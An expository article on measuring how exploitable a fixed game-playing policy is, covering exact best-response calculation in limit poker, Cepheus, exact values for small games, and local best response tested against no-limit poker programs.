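# Approximate best-response methods for estimating how exploitable a fixed policy is

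## Exploitability, best responses and why a search gives a lower bound

A policy, which game theorists also call a strategy, gives the probability of each action in every situation a player can face. Its exploitability is how much more a worst-case opponent wins from it, on average, than from perfect play. If the exploitability is zero, an opponent gains nothing by knowing the policy in full.

Computing exploitability exactly requires finding the worst-case opponent, which generally means traversing the whole game. Researchers can do this for small games and, with a lot of work, for one common form of poker, but no-limit poker, chess and Go are far too large. Approximate best-response methods instead search for an opponent that does well against one particular policy and report what that opponent wins. The approach developed in computer poker, and researchers now also use it on Go and other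 games, partly to see how trained programs fail when an opponent pushes them into unfamiliar positions.

### Policies, equilibrium and the value of a game

The games here have two players and are zero-sum, so whatever one player wins the other loses. Many involve hidden information. An information state consists of everything one player has observed up to a decision, so it groups together all the histories that the player cannot tell apart. In poker those histories differ only in the opponent's private cards, while in chess and Go both players see everything, so each information state contains a single history. A policy $\pi_i$ for player $i$ maps each information state to a probability distribution over the legal actions.

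Write $u_i(\pi_1,\pi_2)$ for the average payoff to player $i$ when the two policies meet, with $u_2=-u_1$. Suppose player 1 must pick a policy knowing that player 2 will answer with the most damaging one. The most that player 1 can secure is the game value:

$$v_1=\max_{\pi_1}\min_{\pi_2}u_1(\pi_1,\pi_2)=\min_{\pi_2}\max_{\pi_1}u_1(\pi_1,\pi_2),\qquad v_2=-v_1.$$

The value of a game need not be zero. Kuhn poker is a toy game with three cards, one card per player and a single round of betting. *AlphaExploitem* (Murgoci, Spaan and Oren, 2026) gives its value as −1/18 of a chip per hand for the player who acts first, so that player loses slightly on average even when both sides play perfectly.

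A Nash equilibrium is a pair of policies from which neither player can gain by switching alone. In two-player zero-sum games an equilibrium policy guarantees its player at least the game value against any opponent, and this is what "perfect play" means in the definition of exploitability. A best response is the policy that earns the most against a given fixed one:

$$b_2(\pi_1)\in\arg\max_{\pi_2}u_2(\pi_1,\pi_2).$$

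There may be several best responses to the same policy, but they all earn the same amount.

### Exploitability, NashConv and a factor of two

For a policy in one seat, Johanson, Waugh and colleagues (2011), in *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games*, define exploitability as the shortfall from the game value against a best response, $\varepsilon_1(\pi_1)=v_1-u_1(\pi_1,b_2(\pi_1))$. A poker program needs a policy for each seat, since players swap positions after every hand, so they average over the two:

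$$\varepsilon(\pi)=\frac{u_2(\pi_1,b_2(\pi_1))+u_1(b_1(\pi_2),\pi_2)}{2}.$$

The game value has dropped out, because $v_1+v_2=0$. That is convenient, since in a large game nobody may know it.

A closely related quantity, NashConv, adds up what each player could gain by switching to a best response:

$$\text{NashConv}(\pi)=\sum_i\big[u_i(b_i(\pi_{-i}),\pi_{-i})-u_i(\pi)\big],$$

where $\pi_{-i}$ is the other player's policy. In a zero-sum game the terms $u_i(\pi)$ cancel, so NashConv equals the numerator of the formula before it and exploitability is half of NashConv. *OpenSpiel* (2019), which describes a standard software library for research on games, uses this convention, with a small correction for games such as chess in which the two scores sum to a constant other than zero.

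Some papers don't divide the sum of the two players' gains by two. *Last-Iterate Convergence with Full and Noisy Feedback in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2022) calls the undivided sum exploitability. In *Multi-agent imitation learning with function approximation*, Viano, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) use the larger of the two gains, which lies between half the sum and the full sum. A replication study, *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in OpenSpiel* (2021), reported everything in the halved form because the original papers used a mix of halved and undivided sums.

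Exploitability in poker is usually measured in mbb/h, or thousandths of a big blind per hand. The big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that open a hand. A player who always folds loses the small blind (500) in one seat and the big blind (1,000) in the other. Johanson and colleagues list the average, 750, as this player's exploitability. In the 2022 conference version of *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers, Bard and colleagues list 1,500 because their table reports NashConv instead of the average. For a player who always calls in limit poker, the older paper lists 1,163 and the newer one lists 2,330. For scale, Johanson and colleagues cite a rule of thumb among professionals that a strong player should aim to win at least 50 mbb/h.

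### A worked example in rock-paper-scissors

In rock-paper-scissors with a payoff of 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a tie, the game value is 0 and the equilibrium policy plays each move a third of the time. A fixed policy that favours rock might play it with probability 0.5, and paper and scissors with probability 0.25 each. Different opponents win different amounts from this policy on average.

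| Opponent's policy | Calculation | Average win per game |
|---|---|---|
| Always paper | 0.5 − 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Half paper, half rock | (0.25 + 0) / 2 | 0.125 |
| Always rock | 0.25 − 0.25 | 0 |
| Always scissors | 0.25 − 0.5 | −0.25 |

Always playing paper is the best response to the rock-heavy policy. Its expected payoff is 0.25, and mixing in any other move would lower that, so the policy's exploitability is exactly 0.25.

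Suppose a researcher did not know this and had found only the half-paper, half-rock opponent. Its winnings would still prove that the policy is exploitable for at least 0.125. The same reasoning covers any legal opponent $\pi_2'$ in any game:

$$u_2(\pi_1,\pi_2')\le\max_{\pi_2}u_2(\pi_1,\pi_2)=u_2(\pi_1,b_2(\pi_1)).$$

Subtracting the game value from both sides, or averaging over the two seats, makes the right-hand side the exploitability. Lisý and Bowling (2016) base their poker method on this argument in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*. Their searcher plays a legal poker strategy, so on average it cannot win more than the worst-case opponent. The bound is an equality only when the search has found a best response.

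A researcher who tried only always-rock would have measured 0. The equilibrium policy would give the same result, since every opponent breaks even against it. So a result of 0 could come from a policy with no weakness or from one that loses a quarter of a point per game to anyone who plays paper. Lisý and Bowling give a much more extreme example from no-limit poker. When they allowed their searcher only to fold or call, it won nothing from a player who always calls. The best response to that player waits until all the cards are out, then bets its whole stack of 200 big blinds whenever it is more likely than not to win. It bets on half the hands and wins three quarters of those bets, so it gains 0.5 × (0.75 − 0.25) × 200, or about 50 big blinds per hand.

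The inequality applies only to legal opponents, which cannot see hidden information. In rock-paper-scissors, an opponent that could see the other player's hand would win every game against any policy, so its wins would not measure how exploitable the policy is. For this reason, the search in the preprint of *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) does not use the true hidden state. A search can, however, use the victim's action probabilities freely, because the definition of a best response assumes that the opponent knows the victim's policy.

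The bound also concerns averages, and a finite match estimates an average with noise. In Lisý and Bowling's experiments 100,000 hands could still leave a margin of more than 100 mbb/h either way. How the opponent came about makes no difference. It might have trained against a crude copy of the victim, or come from a guess, and what it wins from the real victim is still a valid lower bound. It is therefore safe to try several searches and keep the best result, as in *Mean-Field Diffuser* (2026), where the estimate is the highest score among three separately trained opponents. (Picking the highest of several noisy averages does push the figure up a little, unless the winner then plays a fresh set of games.)

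### Why a fixed opponent leaves a single-agent problem

Against the rock-heavy policy, an opponent faces something like a slot machine with three levers that pay 0.25, 0 and −0.25 on average. Nobody on the other side reacts, and the task is to find the best lever. The same thing happens in longer games. Let $T(s'\mid s,a,a_v)$ be the probability that the game moves from state $s$ to state $s'$ when the exploiter (the agent looking for weaknesses) plays $a$ and the victim plays $a_v$. If the victim's policy $\pi_v$ never changes, the exploiter can fold it into the rules:

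$$T'(s'\mid s,a)=\sum_{a_v}\pi_v(a_v\mid s)\,T(s'\mid s,a,a_v).$$

The remaining problem is a Markov decision process, the standard model of one agent acting in an uncertain environment. *Adversarial Policies* (2019), a study of attacks on agents trained by reinforcement learning, sets up its attacks this way. It adds that an attacker who can only watch the victim's moves does not know $T'$, even if they know all the rules, and so has to learn by playing. In poker the exploiter also cannot see the victim's cards, which makes the problem partially observable, as Murgoci and colleagues describe it.

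The optimal policy in this single-agent problem is a best response, so any general method for planning or reinforcement learning can also be used to estimate exploitability. The exploiter doesn't need to randomise, because a mixture of actions never has a higher expected return than the best single action. The reduction requires the victim's policy to stay fixed. If the victim learns between games, the exploiter's environment changes and the measured winnings no longer correspond to any one policy. The problem can still be enormous. Lisý and Bowling count over $10^{160}$ decision points in no-limit Texas hold'em.

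### Match results measure something else

One way to evaluate a program is to play it against other programs. The amount it loses in a match is a lower bound on its exploitability, because a best response would win at least as much, but this bound is usually very loose. Johanson and colleagues computed the exact exploitability of entrants in the 2010 Annual Computer Poker Competition. Littlerock lost 77 mbb/h to the top-ranked entrant, Rockhopper, but was exploitable for 422 mbb/h. Match results can also rank programs differently from exploitability. Rockhopper beat Hyperborean by 3 ± 2 mbb/h, but was exploitable for 300 mbb/h, compared with 135 mbb/h for Hyperborean.

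One problem with head-to-head results is that they can be intransitive, so that A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who always plays paper wins a tournament full of always-rock players but loses every game to scissors. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, argue that intransitivity makes it hard to infer relative strength from head-to-head play, and that results from different papers aren't comparable because the papers use different opponents. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) similarly warns that testing against fixed baselines can reward brittle agents that have learned one opponent's quirks.

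Testing against an equilibrium policy, which has no quirks of its own, does not avoid this problem either. An equilibrium policy cannot be exploited, but it does not necessarily exploit an opponent's mistakes. In rock-paper-scissors, the uniform policy only ties on average with a player who always throws rock. Murgoci and colleagues give exact figures for two crude strategies in Kuhn poker. The "nit" bets or calls only with the king, while the "maniac" also bets every jack and calls with every queen. A best response wins 0.25 chips a hand from each of them, but the equilibrium policy, averaged over seats, wins exactly 0 from both. In the strategy tables, the equilibrium policy itself sometimes bluffs with a jack and sometimes calls with a queen, and against an equilibrium opponent those choices earn the same as their alternatives. The maniac always takes the aggressive option and the nit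 always takes the passive one, so neither loses chips on average to an equilibrium policy that does not adapt to them.

Weaker play costs something against a near-equilibrium opponent, though often much less than it could. In Leduc poker, a slightly larger toy game with six cards, Timbers and colleagues played a near-equilibrium policy against a poorly trained agent. It won 0.72 per game, about 30% of what a best response would have taken. (The agent's NashConv is 4.78. Anyone who forgets to halve it gets 15%.)

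Perfect play is also an inadequate test in games without hidden information. Viano and colleagues trained programs to imitate expert play in Connect Four, and they point out that a perfect solver is a poor substitute for a best response to such a program, because the program may have memorised the expert lines and be fragile elsewhere. Their test opponent uses the solver's evaluations, but when its position is theoretically lost, it plays random inferior moves that don't lose at once, to lead the program into positions it has never seen. As soon as the program errs, the opponent switches to perfect play and wins.

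A policy with low exploitability cannot lose much to any opponent over a set of games with alternating seats, and Rudolph and colleagues observe that such policies also tend to win reliably in complex games. High exploitability, however, is a poor predictor of how a policy will do against opponents who do not know its weakness.

### Win-or-lose games

That gap is widest in games like chess and Go, which have no chance element. Suppose a chess program always plays the same move in the same position and beats every grandmaster, but loses to one obscure line as White and another as Black. A best response plays the right line every time and wins every game. The best response to a program that resigns on its first move also wins every game, so the two programs have the same exploitability, the maximum possible. The 2020 preprint by Timbers and colleagues makes this point with nearly the same example.

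Poker largely avoids this problem because losses vary with the cards dealt and the size of the bets, and a flaw in a policy loses money only in the hands where it comes up. In a deterministic game against a deterministic program, an exploiter that finds one winning line can replay it and win every game. If the program randomises its moves, the exploiter can no longer replay the same game at will, and its win rate can fall anywhere between the extremes. But a win rate close to 100% doesn't distinguish a nearly sound program from a hopeless one.

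Timbers and colleagues call exact exploitability "neither feasible nor useful" in large games of perfect information, and propose also looking at how much training an exploiter needs before it starts to win. "Not useful" seems too strong, because anyone who relies on a program against hostile opponents would want to know that a losing line exists, even if exploitability doesn't measure how hard that line is to find.

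## Exact best responses in limit poker and how far exact calculation now reaches

When a game is small enough to traverse completely, a program can calculate an exact best response instead of searching for a good one. It makes two passes over the game tree, which contains every possible sequence of deals and actions. On the way down, it calculates how likely the cards and the victim's policy are to lead to each hidden situation. On the way back up, it picks the exploiter's best action at each information state.

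### The two passes

Let $h$ be a history, meaning one complete record of the cards and actions so far. Its weight is

$$w(h)=c(h)\prod_{(I_v,a_v)}\pi_v(a_v\mid I_v),$$

where $c(h)$ is the probability of the chance events in $h$ and the product runs over the victim's actions on the way there. The exploiter's own probabilities stay out of the weight, because they are what the calculation has to find. The second pass starts from the exploiter's last decisions and moves towards the beginning of the game. At each information state $I$ it computes

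$$V(I)=\max_a\Big[\sum_{z\in Z(I,a)}w(z)\,u(z)+\sum_{I'\in N(I,a)}V(I')\Big].$$

Here $Z(I,a)$ is the set of endings that can follow action $a$ before the exploiter acts again, $u(z)$ is the exploiter's payoff at ending $z$, and $N(I,a)$ is the set of the exploiter's next information states. The value of the best response is the sum of $V$ over the exploiter's first information states.

In chess, an exploiter only needs to know how the victim will play from the current position onwards. Schmid (2021), in *Search in Imperfect Information Games*, points out that this is not enough when information is hidden. The exploiter doesn't know which history it is in, and the probability of each depends on how the victim played earlier. It therefore has to weight the possible histories by these probabilities before it can choose a best response.

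### A hand of Kuhn poker

In Kuhn poker, each player puts in one chip and receives one card from a deck containing a jack, a queen and a king. The first player can bet another chip or pass. The second player can call a bet or fold, and can bet or pass after a pass. If the second player bets, the first calls or folds. The winner gains two chips if someone called a bet and one chip otherwise.

Suppose the victim acts second and plays the equilibrium policy with one mistake. With the king it always bets or calls. With the queen it passes after a pass and calls a bet a third of the time. With the jack it folds to a bet, but after a pass it bluffs half the time instead of the equilibrium policy's third.

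Suppose the exploiter holds the queen. Each of the six possible deals has probability 1/6, so the victim's king and jack each start with a weight of 1/6. If the exploiter passes and the victim bets, the king's weight stays at 1/6 and the jack's falls to 1/12. Calling contributes −2 × 1/6 + 2 × 1/12 = −1/6 of a chip to the average result, and folding contributes −1 × (1/6 + 1/12) = −1/4, so the exploiter should call.

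One step earlier, passing is worth that −1/6 plus 1/12 for the times when the victim has the jack and doesn't bluff, or −1/12 in total. Betting at once is worth −2 × 1/6 + 1 × 1/6 = −1/6, because the king calls and the jack folds. The best plan with a queen is therefore to pass and then call. The same arithmetic for all three cards gives:

| Exploiter's card | Bet at once | Pass, then fold to a bet | Pass, then call a bet |
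|---|---|---|---|
| Jack | −1/3 | −1/3 | −1/2 |
| Queen | −1/6 | −1/6 | −1/12 |
| King | 7/18 | 1/6 | 5/12 |

The best entries in the three rows add up to 0, so the best response breaks even. But the first player would lose 1/18 of a chip per hand under perfect play, so the victim's policy in this seat is exploitable for 1/18 of a chip per hand.

The result depends on the weights. If the victim bluffed with only a quarter of its jacks, calling with the queen would be worth −6/24 and folding −5/24, so the exploiter should fold. An exploiter that treated the king and jack as equally likely after a bet would call in both cases.

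### Why the exploiter needs a good memory

Choosing the best action separately at each information state only works if the exploiter has perfect recall, meaning it never forgets anything it has seen or done. Its information states then form a tree, and a choice in one branch can't affect another. The calculation visits each part of the game tree a fixed number of times, so its running time is proportional to the tree's size.

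Koller and Megiddo (1992) proved that deciding whether a player without perfect recall can guarantee a given payoff is NP-hard, so nobody knows an efficient algorithm for it. If both players have perfect recall, Koller and Megiddo's algorithm finds an optimal strategy in time polynomial in the size of the game tree.

When the victim's policy is fixed, finding a best response is a one-player problem. *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* (2026) covers this case, in which finding a forgetful player's optimal strategy is NP-hard even to within a fixed margin of error. *Solution Concepts in A-Loss Recall Games* (2016) gives an example in which choosing the best action at every information state does not produce a best response. If a player can pass through the same information state twice in one game, the best response may have to randomise. A best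 response can still be computed in polynomial time for some games, such as those in which all of a player's forgetting can be traced to forgetting its own actions.

Many poker programs save space by discarding information about their cards from earlier rounds. Johanson and colleagues could still measure exactly how exploitable these programs are, because the exploiting strategy plays the full game and discards nothing.

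### Four speed-ups for limit hold'em

Running time proportional to the size of the tree is practical only if the tree is small enough. In heads-up limit Texas hold'em, two players each hold two private cards and share up to five public ones. They bet in four rounds, with fixed bet sizes and at most four bets per round. In 2011 Johanson and colleagues put the number of game states at $9.17\times10^{17}$ and estimated that visiting them all would take ten years at three billion per second. *Measuring the Size of Large No-Limit Poker Games* (Johanson, 2013) gives a lower count of $3.16\times10^{17}$, which would still take more than three years at that speed. The 2011 paper combined four changes that cut the exact calculation to about a day.

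The main speedup came from walking over public states instead of individual hands. A public state consists of the bets and public cards, without anyone's private cards. The conventional method follows one exploiter hand at a time, and for each one looks up how the victim would have played every hand the victim might hold. The victim can't see the exploiter's cards, so these look-ups return the same answers every time. The faster method passes a list of weights down the public tree, one for each victim hand, and returns a list of values, one for each exploiter hand. At the exploiter's decisions, it takes the maximum separately for each hand. A player can hold up to 1,326 different hands, so this avoids up to 1,325 of every 1,326 look-ups. The estimated speedup for the whole calculation was about 110-fold.

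Another change made the showdown calculation 7.7 times faster. Once all five public cards are out, each player can have any of 1,081 hands, and comparing every pair takes more than a million steps. Because the payoff depends only on which hand ranks higher, the program can instead sort the hands by strength and move up the list, keeping running totals of the victim's weight below and above the current hand. The two players cannot hold the same card, so the program subtracts the weight of all victim hands that contain either of the exploiter's cards. This subtracts the weight of the hand with both cards twice, so the program adds it back once.

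The program also does less work by treating suits as interchangeable. Before any public cards appear, a two of hearts is worth the same as a two of spades, so the program can evaluate one deal from each set of equivalent deals and multiply the result by the size of the set. This shrinks the public tree by a factor of 21.5, but is valid only if the fixed policy also plays equivalent deals the same way.

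Finally, the work can be split across processors. After the first betting round, the tree divides into 24,570 independent pieces, counting both seats, and each took about 4.5 minutes. The whole calculation would take 76 days on one processor, or just over a day on 72.

### What the exact values revealed

Johanson and colleagues measured the exploitability of more than three dozen strategies, using about ten processor-years in total. They checked their figure for a player who always raises, 3,698 mbb/h, against one that a member of an online poker forum had calculated independently in 2007, and the two agreed.

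Match results and exploitability can disagree partly because not every designer aims for low exploitability. PULPO's designers accepted higher exploitability in order to win more against weak opponents, and the program won the total-winnings event at the 2010 competition. PULPO lost only 9 ± 2 mbb/h to Rockhopper, while GS6 lost 37 ± 6, but PULPO was exploitable for 399 mbb/h and GS6 for 318.

Researchers also used the exact values to test the standard way of building poker programs, which was to solve an abstraction (a smaller version of the game that groups similar hands) and use the solution in the real game. Experiments with toy games had shown that a finer abstraction can produce a more exploitable strategy. This seemed uncommon in limit hold'em, where larger abstractions of the same type consistently gave less exploitable strategies.

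As the solving algorithm ran on a given abstraction, the strategy's exploitability in the real game fell quickly at first and then slowly rose, even though its exploitability within the abstraction kept falling. The paper compares this to overfitting, where a model keeps improving on its training data while getting worse on new data. A strategy computed for a distorted game that paid winners 7% extra was also slightly less exploitable in the real game than the undistorted solution (227 mbb/h against 235). So a policy's exploitability within an abstraction, which is easy to compute, is not a safe substitute for its exploitability in the real game.

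### Cepheus and the meaning of "essentially solved"

The least exploitable program in the 2011 study lost 135 mbb/h to a best response. Bowling, Burch and colleagues presented Cepheus, a strategy for the full game, in *Heads-up Limit Hold'em Poker is Solved* (2015). They measured its exploitability at 0.986 mbb/h with the accelerated best-response calculation.

CFR+ produced Cepheus by having two copies of a strategy play each other repeatedly. At each information state, the algorithm tracks each action's regret, which is how much better that action would have done, and shifts towards actions with positive regret. Regret also gives upper bounds on exploitability. The run took 68.5 days on 200 computers with 24 cores each, or 900 core-years. The regrets and strategy would have filled 262 terabytes uncompressed. Going by these figures, checking a limit hold'em strategy exactly takes thousands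 of times less computation than finding one this good, though the two computations ran on different hardware.

An exploitability of 0.986 isn't zero, so the authors had to say what would count as solved. They imagined a person who plays a perfect best response to Cepheus for 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, every day for 70 years. That comes to about 61 million hands. The result of a single hand has a standard deviation of about 5 big blinds, so luck alone can hide an average advantage of up to

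$$\frac{1.64\times5}{\sqrt{200\times12\times365\times70}}\approx0.00105\text{ big blinds per hand}$$

at 95% confidence. They therefore called the game "essentially solved" if the exploitability is below 1 mbb/h. Even after such a lifetime, the worst-case opponent would have at least a 1-in-20 chance of being behind. The threshold depends on how noisy poker is and how fast people play it. A computer playing a thousand hands a second would get through the same number of hands in 17 hours.

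The two best responses also bound the value of the game. The dealer wins between 87.7 and 89.7 mbb/h under perfect play, and the width of that interval is Cepheus's NashConv, which is twice its exploitability.

Bowling, Burch and colleagues (2017) republished the paper in extended form and added matches between Cepheus and older programs. In each match below, the programs played a million deals twice, swapping seats the second time to reduce the effect of luck.

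| Program | Exploitability (mbb/h) | Loss to Cepheus (mbb/h) |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2007 | 298 | 27.4 ± 2.9 |
| Polaris 2008 | 235 | 22.2 ± 2.6 |
| Hyperborean 2009 | 441 | 18.9 ± 2.6 |
| Hyperborean 2010 | 135 | 10.8 ± 2.5 |
| Hyperborean 2011 | 106 | 8.0 ± 2.4 |
| CFR-BR 2012 | 37 | 9.2 ± 2.6 |

Cepheus won only 4% to 25% of what a best response would have won. Hyperborean 2009 did better against Cepheus than its predecessors had, but was far more exploitable. Its designers had solved a very detailed abstraction in separate pieces, which does not guarantee worst-case performance.

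An older program, PsOpti4, also played Cepheus, but Bowling and colleagues have no exploitability figure for it because it takes too long to choose its actions. An exact calculation needs a program's action probabilities at every information state it can reach. The exploitability of any program that computes for a while before each move is therefore hard to calculate exactly, even in a game of manageable size.

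### Exact values for five other games

For years few researchers could use exact calculation outside poker, because efficient code for large games is hard to write. Most papers reported exploitability in Leduc poker, which has a few hundred information states, or relied on match results. Rudolph and colleagues released exp-a-spiel, a software package that computes exact exploitability for five larger games.

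One of them is a version of Liar's Dice in which each player secretly rolls two five-sided dice. The other four are versions of tic-tac-toe and Hex (in which players try to connect opposite edges of the board), played on nine-cell boards where players can't see each other's moves. In the "classical" rules, a player who tries an occupied cell chooses again, while in the "abrupt" rules they lose the turn. The largest of the five, abrupt Dark Hex, has 29 billion states but only 27 million information states.

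The package takes advantage of that difference through the sequence form, a way of writing down policies that dates from the 1960s. A sequence is one player's own series of observations and actions, up to and including a particular action. Its weight is the product of the probabilities that the player's policy gives to those actions. If $x$ and $y$ are the lists of weights for the two players, the average payoff to player 1 is

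$$u_1=x^\top A\,y,$$

where each entry of the matrix $A$ adds up the payoffs, multiplied by the chance probabilities, of all endings that fit one pair of sequences.

When player 2 is the victim, $y$ is fixed and the program computes $g=Ay$. The list $g$ has one entry for each of the exploiter's sequences, equal to the first sum in the formula for $V(I)$ above. (In the Kuhn example, the entry for passing with the queen and then calling is −1/6.) Because $g$ already accounts for all the hidden information, the backward pass runs over only the exploiter's information states, with time and memory proportional to their number.

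The sequence form is about a thousand times more compact than the game trees, so it fits in an ordinary computer's memory. The matrix $A$ would not fit, so the program generates its entries as needed, splitting the work by the 81 possible pairs of opening moves across parallel processor threads. The compact form mainly saves memory, since the program still has to generate $A$ for every calculation. Liar's Dice allows a further shortcut because all bids are public and all the dice are rolled at the start, so the program can work through public states much as the poker calculation does. In the board games, the moves themselves are hidden, so almost nothing is public.

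Computing exploitability with the exp-a-spiel library takes roughly 30 to 90 seconds, depending on the game and the machine. On a 24-core processor with 256 gigabytes of memory, Rudolph and colleagues recorded best-response times of 11 seconds for Liar's Dice, 27 seconds for both forms of tic-tac-toe and 47 seconds for both forms of Hex. The standard OpenSpiel library ran out of memory on all five games. On a smaller version of Liar's Dice that both libraries could handle, OpenSpiel took 527 seconds and exp-a-spiel took 0.45 seconds.

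That speed made it possible to measure the exact exploitability of policies from 7,000 training runs. In those runs, general-purpose reinforcement learning methods did at least as well as the specialised game-theoretic methods tested, contrary to a common belief in the field. Exact values in games of this size can also be used to check learned estimates.

### Where exact calculation stops

The new games are still tiny compared with limit hold'em, which has about ten million times as many information states as abrupt Dark Hex. Since 2011, exact calculation has become quick and widely available, but the size of the largest game measured has not increased.

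| Game | States | Information states | Exact best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liar's Dice (two five-sided dice each) | 2.4 × 10⁸ | 1.6 × 10⁷ | 11 seconds |
| Abrupt Dark Hex (3 × 3) | 2.9 × 10¹⁰ | 2.7 × 10⁷ | 47 seconds |
| Limit hold'em | 3.2 × 10¹⁷ | 3.2 × 10¹⁴ | 76 processor-days |
| No-limit hold'em (competition rules) | 6.3 × 10¹⁶⁴ | 6.4 × 10¹⁶¹ | Infeasible |
| Go (19 × 19) | about 10¹⁷⁰ positions | same as positions | Infeasible |

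The kind of speed-up that worked for limit hold'em could not close a gap of 147 orders of magnitude. Just counting the states of the no-limit game took Johanson nearly two days of computing. He couldn't go through the betting sequences one by one, so he counted how many lead to each combination of round, remaining chips and bet to be called.

Most of that size comes from the number of bets a player can choose between. In 2009 the competition used blinds of \$1 and \$2 with \$400 stacks, and the game had about $10^{48}$ information states. The next year it changed to blinds of \$50 and \$100 with \$20,000 stacks. The stacks were still 200 big blinds, but players could now bet any whole number of dollars up to 20,000, and the number of information states rose to more than $10^{161}$. Johanson remarks that distinguishing a \$99 bet from a \$101 bet probably has little benefit with stacks that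 large. Programs for no-limit poker therefore consider only a few bet sizes, but an opponent or a best response can choose any legal size.

To study this weakness with exact calculations, Johanson proposed a miniature no-limit game with 20 cards, two betting rounds and \$20 stacks. It has $3.3\times10^{11}$ states, about a millionth as many as limit hold'em. Lisý and Bowling used an approximate method for the full no-limit game.

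## Local best response and the no-limit poker programs

Local best response (LBR) plays ordinary hands of poker against the victim and works out each action when its turn comes, instead of computing a whole opposing strategy. Lisý and Bowling give it the victim's action probabilities for every hand the victim might hold. From these it calculates the victim's range, the probability distribution over the private cards the victim may have. It then looks one action ahead and assumes nobody will bet after that. Its average winnings are a lower bound on the victim's exploitability.

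### How LBR chooses an action

LBR sees its own two cards, so at the start of play it gives equal probability to the 1,225 of the 1,326 possible hands that contain neither of them. Each time the victim takes an action $a$ in a public state $s$, LBR multiplies the probability $r(h)$ of every hand $h$ by the chance that the victim would have acted this way with it:

$$r(h)\leftarrow\frac{r(h)\,\pi_v(a\mid s,h)}{\sum_{h'}r(h')\,\pi_v(a\mid s,h')}.$$

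This is Bayes' rule, and the result is exact because LBR never groups similar hands together.

LBR also needs its own chance of winning, $w$. It deals every possible combination of the remaining public cards and averages how often its hand beats the victim's range. Folding has a value of 0, so chips already in the pot count as gone. If the pot holds $P$ chips and LBR must add $c$ to stay in, calling is worth

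$$U(\text{call})=wP-(1-w)c.$$

When $c$ is 0, this is the value of checking. To value a bet of $b$ chips on top of the call, LBR adds up the probability $f$ that the victim folds to it. It also recalculates its chance of winning, because the hands that stay in are usually better than the hands that fold. Each hand's new weight is $r(h)$ times the probability that the victim does not fold it, rescaled so that the weights sum to 1. If $w'$ is the chance of winning against this narrower range, the bet is worth

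$$U(b)=fP+(1-f)\big[w'(P+b)-(1-w')(c+b)\big].$$

LBR repeats this for every bet size on a list the researcher chooses. It takes the action with the highest value, or folds if no value is above 0.

Suppose that all the public cards are out, the pot is 4 big blinds, LBR has nothing to call, and the only bet on its list is 4. Half of the victim's range beats LBR's hand, so checking is worth 0.5 × 4 = 2. If LBR bets, the victim will fold 70% of its weaker hands and 30% of its stronger ones. It therefore folds half the time, and LBR wins only 30% of the times that it gets called. The bet is worth

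$$0.5\times4+0.5\times(0.3\times8-0.7\times4)=1.8,$$

so LBR checks. Against a more timid victim, which folds 76% of its weaker hands and 44% of its stronger ones, LBR still wins 30% of the time when called, but the victim now folds 60% of the time. The bet is worth 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × (−0.4) = 2.24, and LBR makes it. The bet loses 0.4 big blinds on average when the victim calls, so all of its profit comes from folds. The formula produces bluffs without any special rule for them.

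Some poker programs choose at random how to interpret an unfamiliar bet, so LBR cannot look up their exact action probabilities. Lisý and Bowling instead average several samples of the program's strategy. The program's real action has to come from a fresh sample, because otherwise LBR would have information about that action that a legal opponent could not have.

### What a test costs

For every bet it considers, LBR has to look up how the victim would respond with each possible hand. With $n$ bet sizes, playing a hand can take up to $1{,}326n+1$ times as much computation as usual. The experiments used up to 56 bet sizes, which makes the factor about 74,000. For programs that solve the rest of the game while they play, the factor is only about $n+1$, because one such computation covers all of the victim's possible hands.

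Lisý and Bowling ran 10 to 20 copies of LBR at a time on each of their 24-core machines. A batch of 1,000 hands took up to half an hour if LBR could only fold or call, and generally up to eight hours with 56 bets. The times varied a lot because reading the tested strategies from a shared disk was an important bottleneck. Each result rests on 100,000 hands, so the longest tests needed up to about 800 hours of running time, or 40 to 80 hours on one machine. Those 800 hours are less than half of the 76 processor-days needed for an exact calculation in limit hold'em, a far smaller game.

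As in the Cepheus matches, the programs played every deal twice with the seats swapped. The researchers also counted what the victim's other possible hands would have won or lost after the same bets. Together these techniques narrowed the confidence intervals by only about 20%.

### Results against the competition programs

Lisý and Bowling tested four programs from the Annual Computer Poker Competition: two versions of the University of Alberta's Hyperborean, plus Slumbot and Act1, which came second and third in 2016. The strategies of all four were computed by solving an abstraction with algorithms related to the one that produced Cepheus. The 2016 winner, Baby Tartanian8, was not tested because its developers could not support the test in time. Lisý and Bowling expected it to be highly exploitable too, since its developers had simplified its strategy to fit the competition's disk limit.

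The table gives LBR's winnings in mbb/h with 95% confidence intervals. In the rows marked "round 3", LBR had to check or call throughout the first two betting rounds. The 56 bets are the all-in bet and 55 sizes from a twentieth of the pot to about 95 times the pot.

| LBR's options | Starts choosing in | Hyperborean 2013 | Hyperborean 2014 | Slumbot 2016 | Act1 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fold, call | Round 1 | 1,048 ± 68 | 721 ± 56 | 522 ± 50 | 407 ± 47 |
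| Fold, call | Round 3 | 1,006 ± 76 | 608 ± 61 | 496 ± 55 | 390 ± 55 |
| Fold, call, pot-sized bet, all-in | Round 3 | 4,040 ± 147 | 3,852 ± 141 | 4,020 ± 115 | 2,597 ± 140 |
| The victim's own bet sizes | Round 3 | 4,743 ± 163 | 4,789 ± 156 | – | – |
| Fold, call, 56 bets | Round 1 | 619 ± 117 | 574 ± 125 | 763 ± 84 | 2,429 ± 134 |
| Fold, call, 56 bets | Round 3 | 5,062 ± 152 | 4,675 ± 152 | 3,763 ± 104 | 3,302 ± 122 |

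Based on the highest figure in each column, all four programs are exploitable for more than 3,180 mbb/h, at 97.5% confidence. A program that folded every hand would lose 750 mbb/h, less than a quarter as much. Yet in the matches between the top three programs of 2016, the winning margin was always below 24 mbb/h.

LBR won hundreds of mbb/h from every program even when it could only fold or call. These winnings came only from having the opponent's exact range and folding at the right times.

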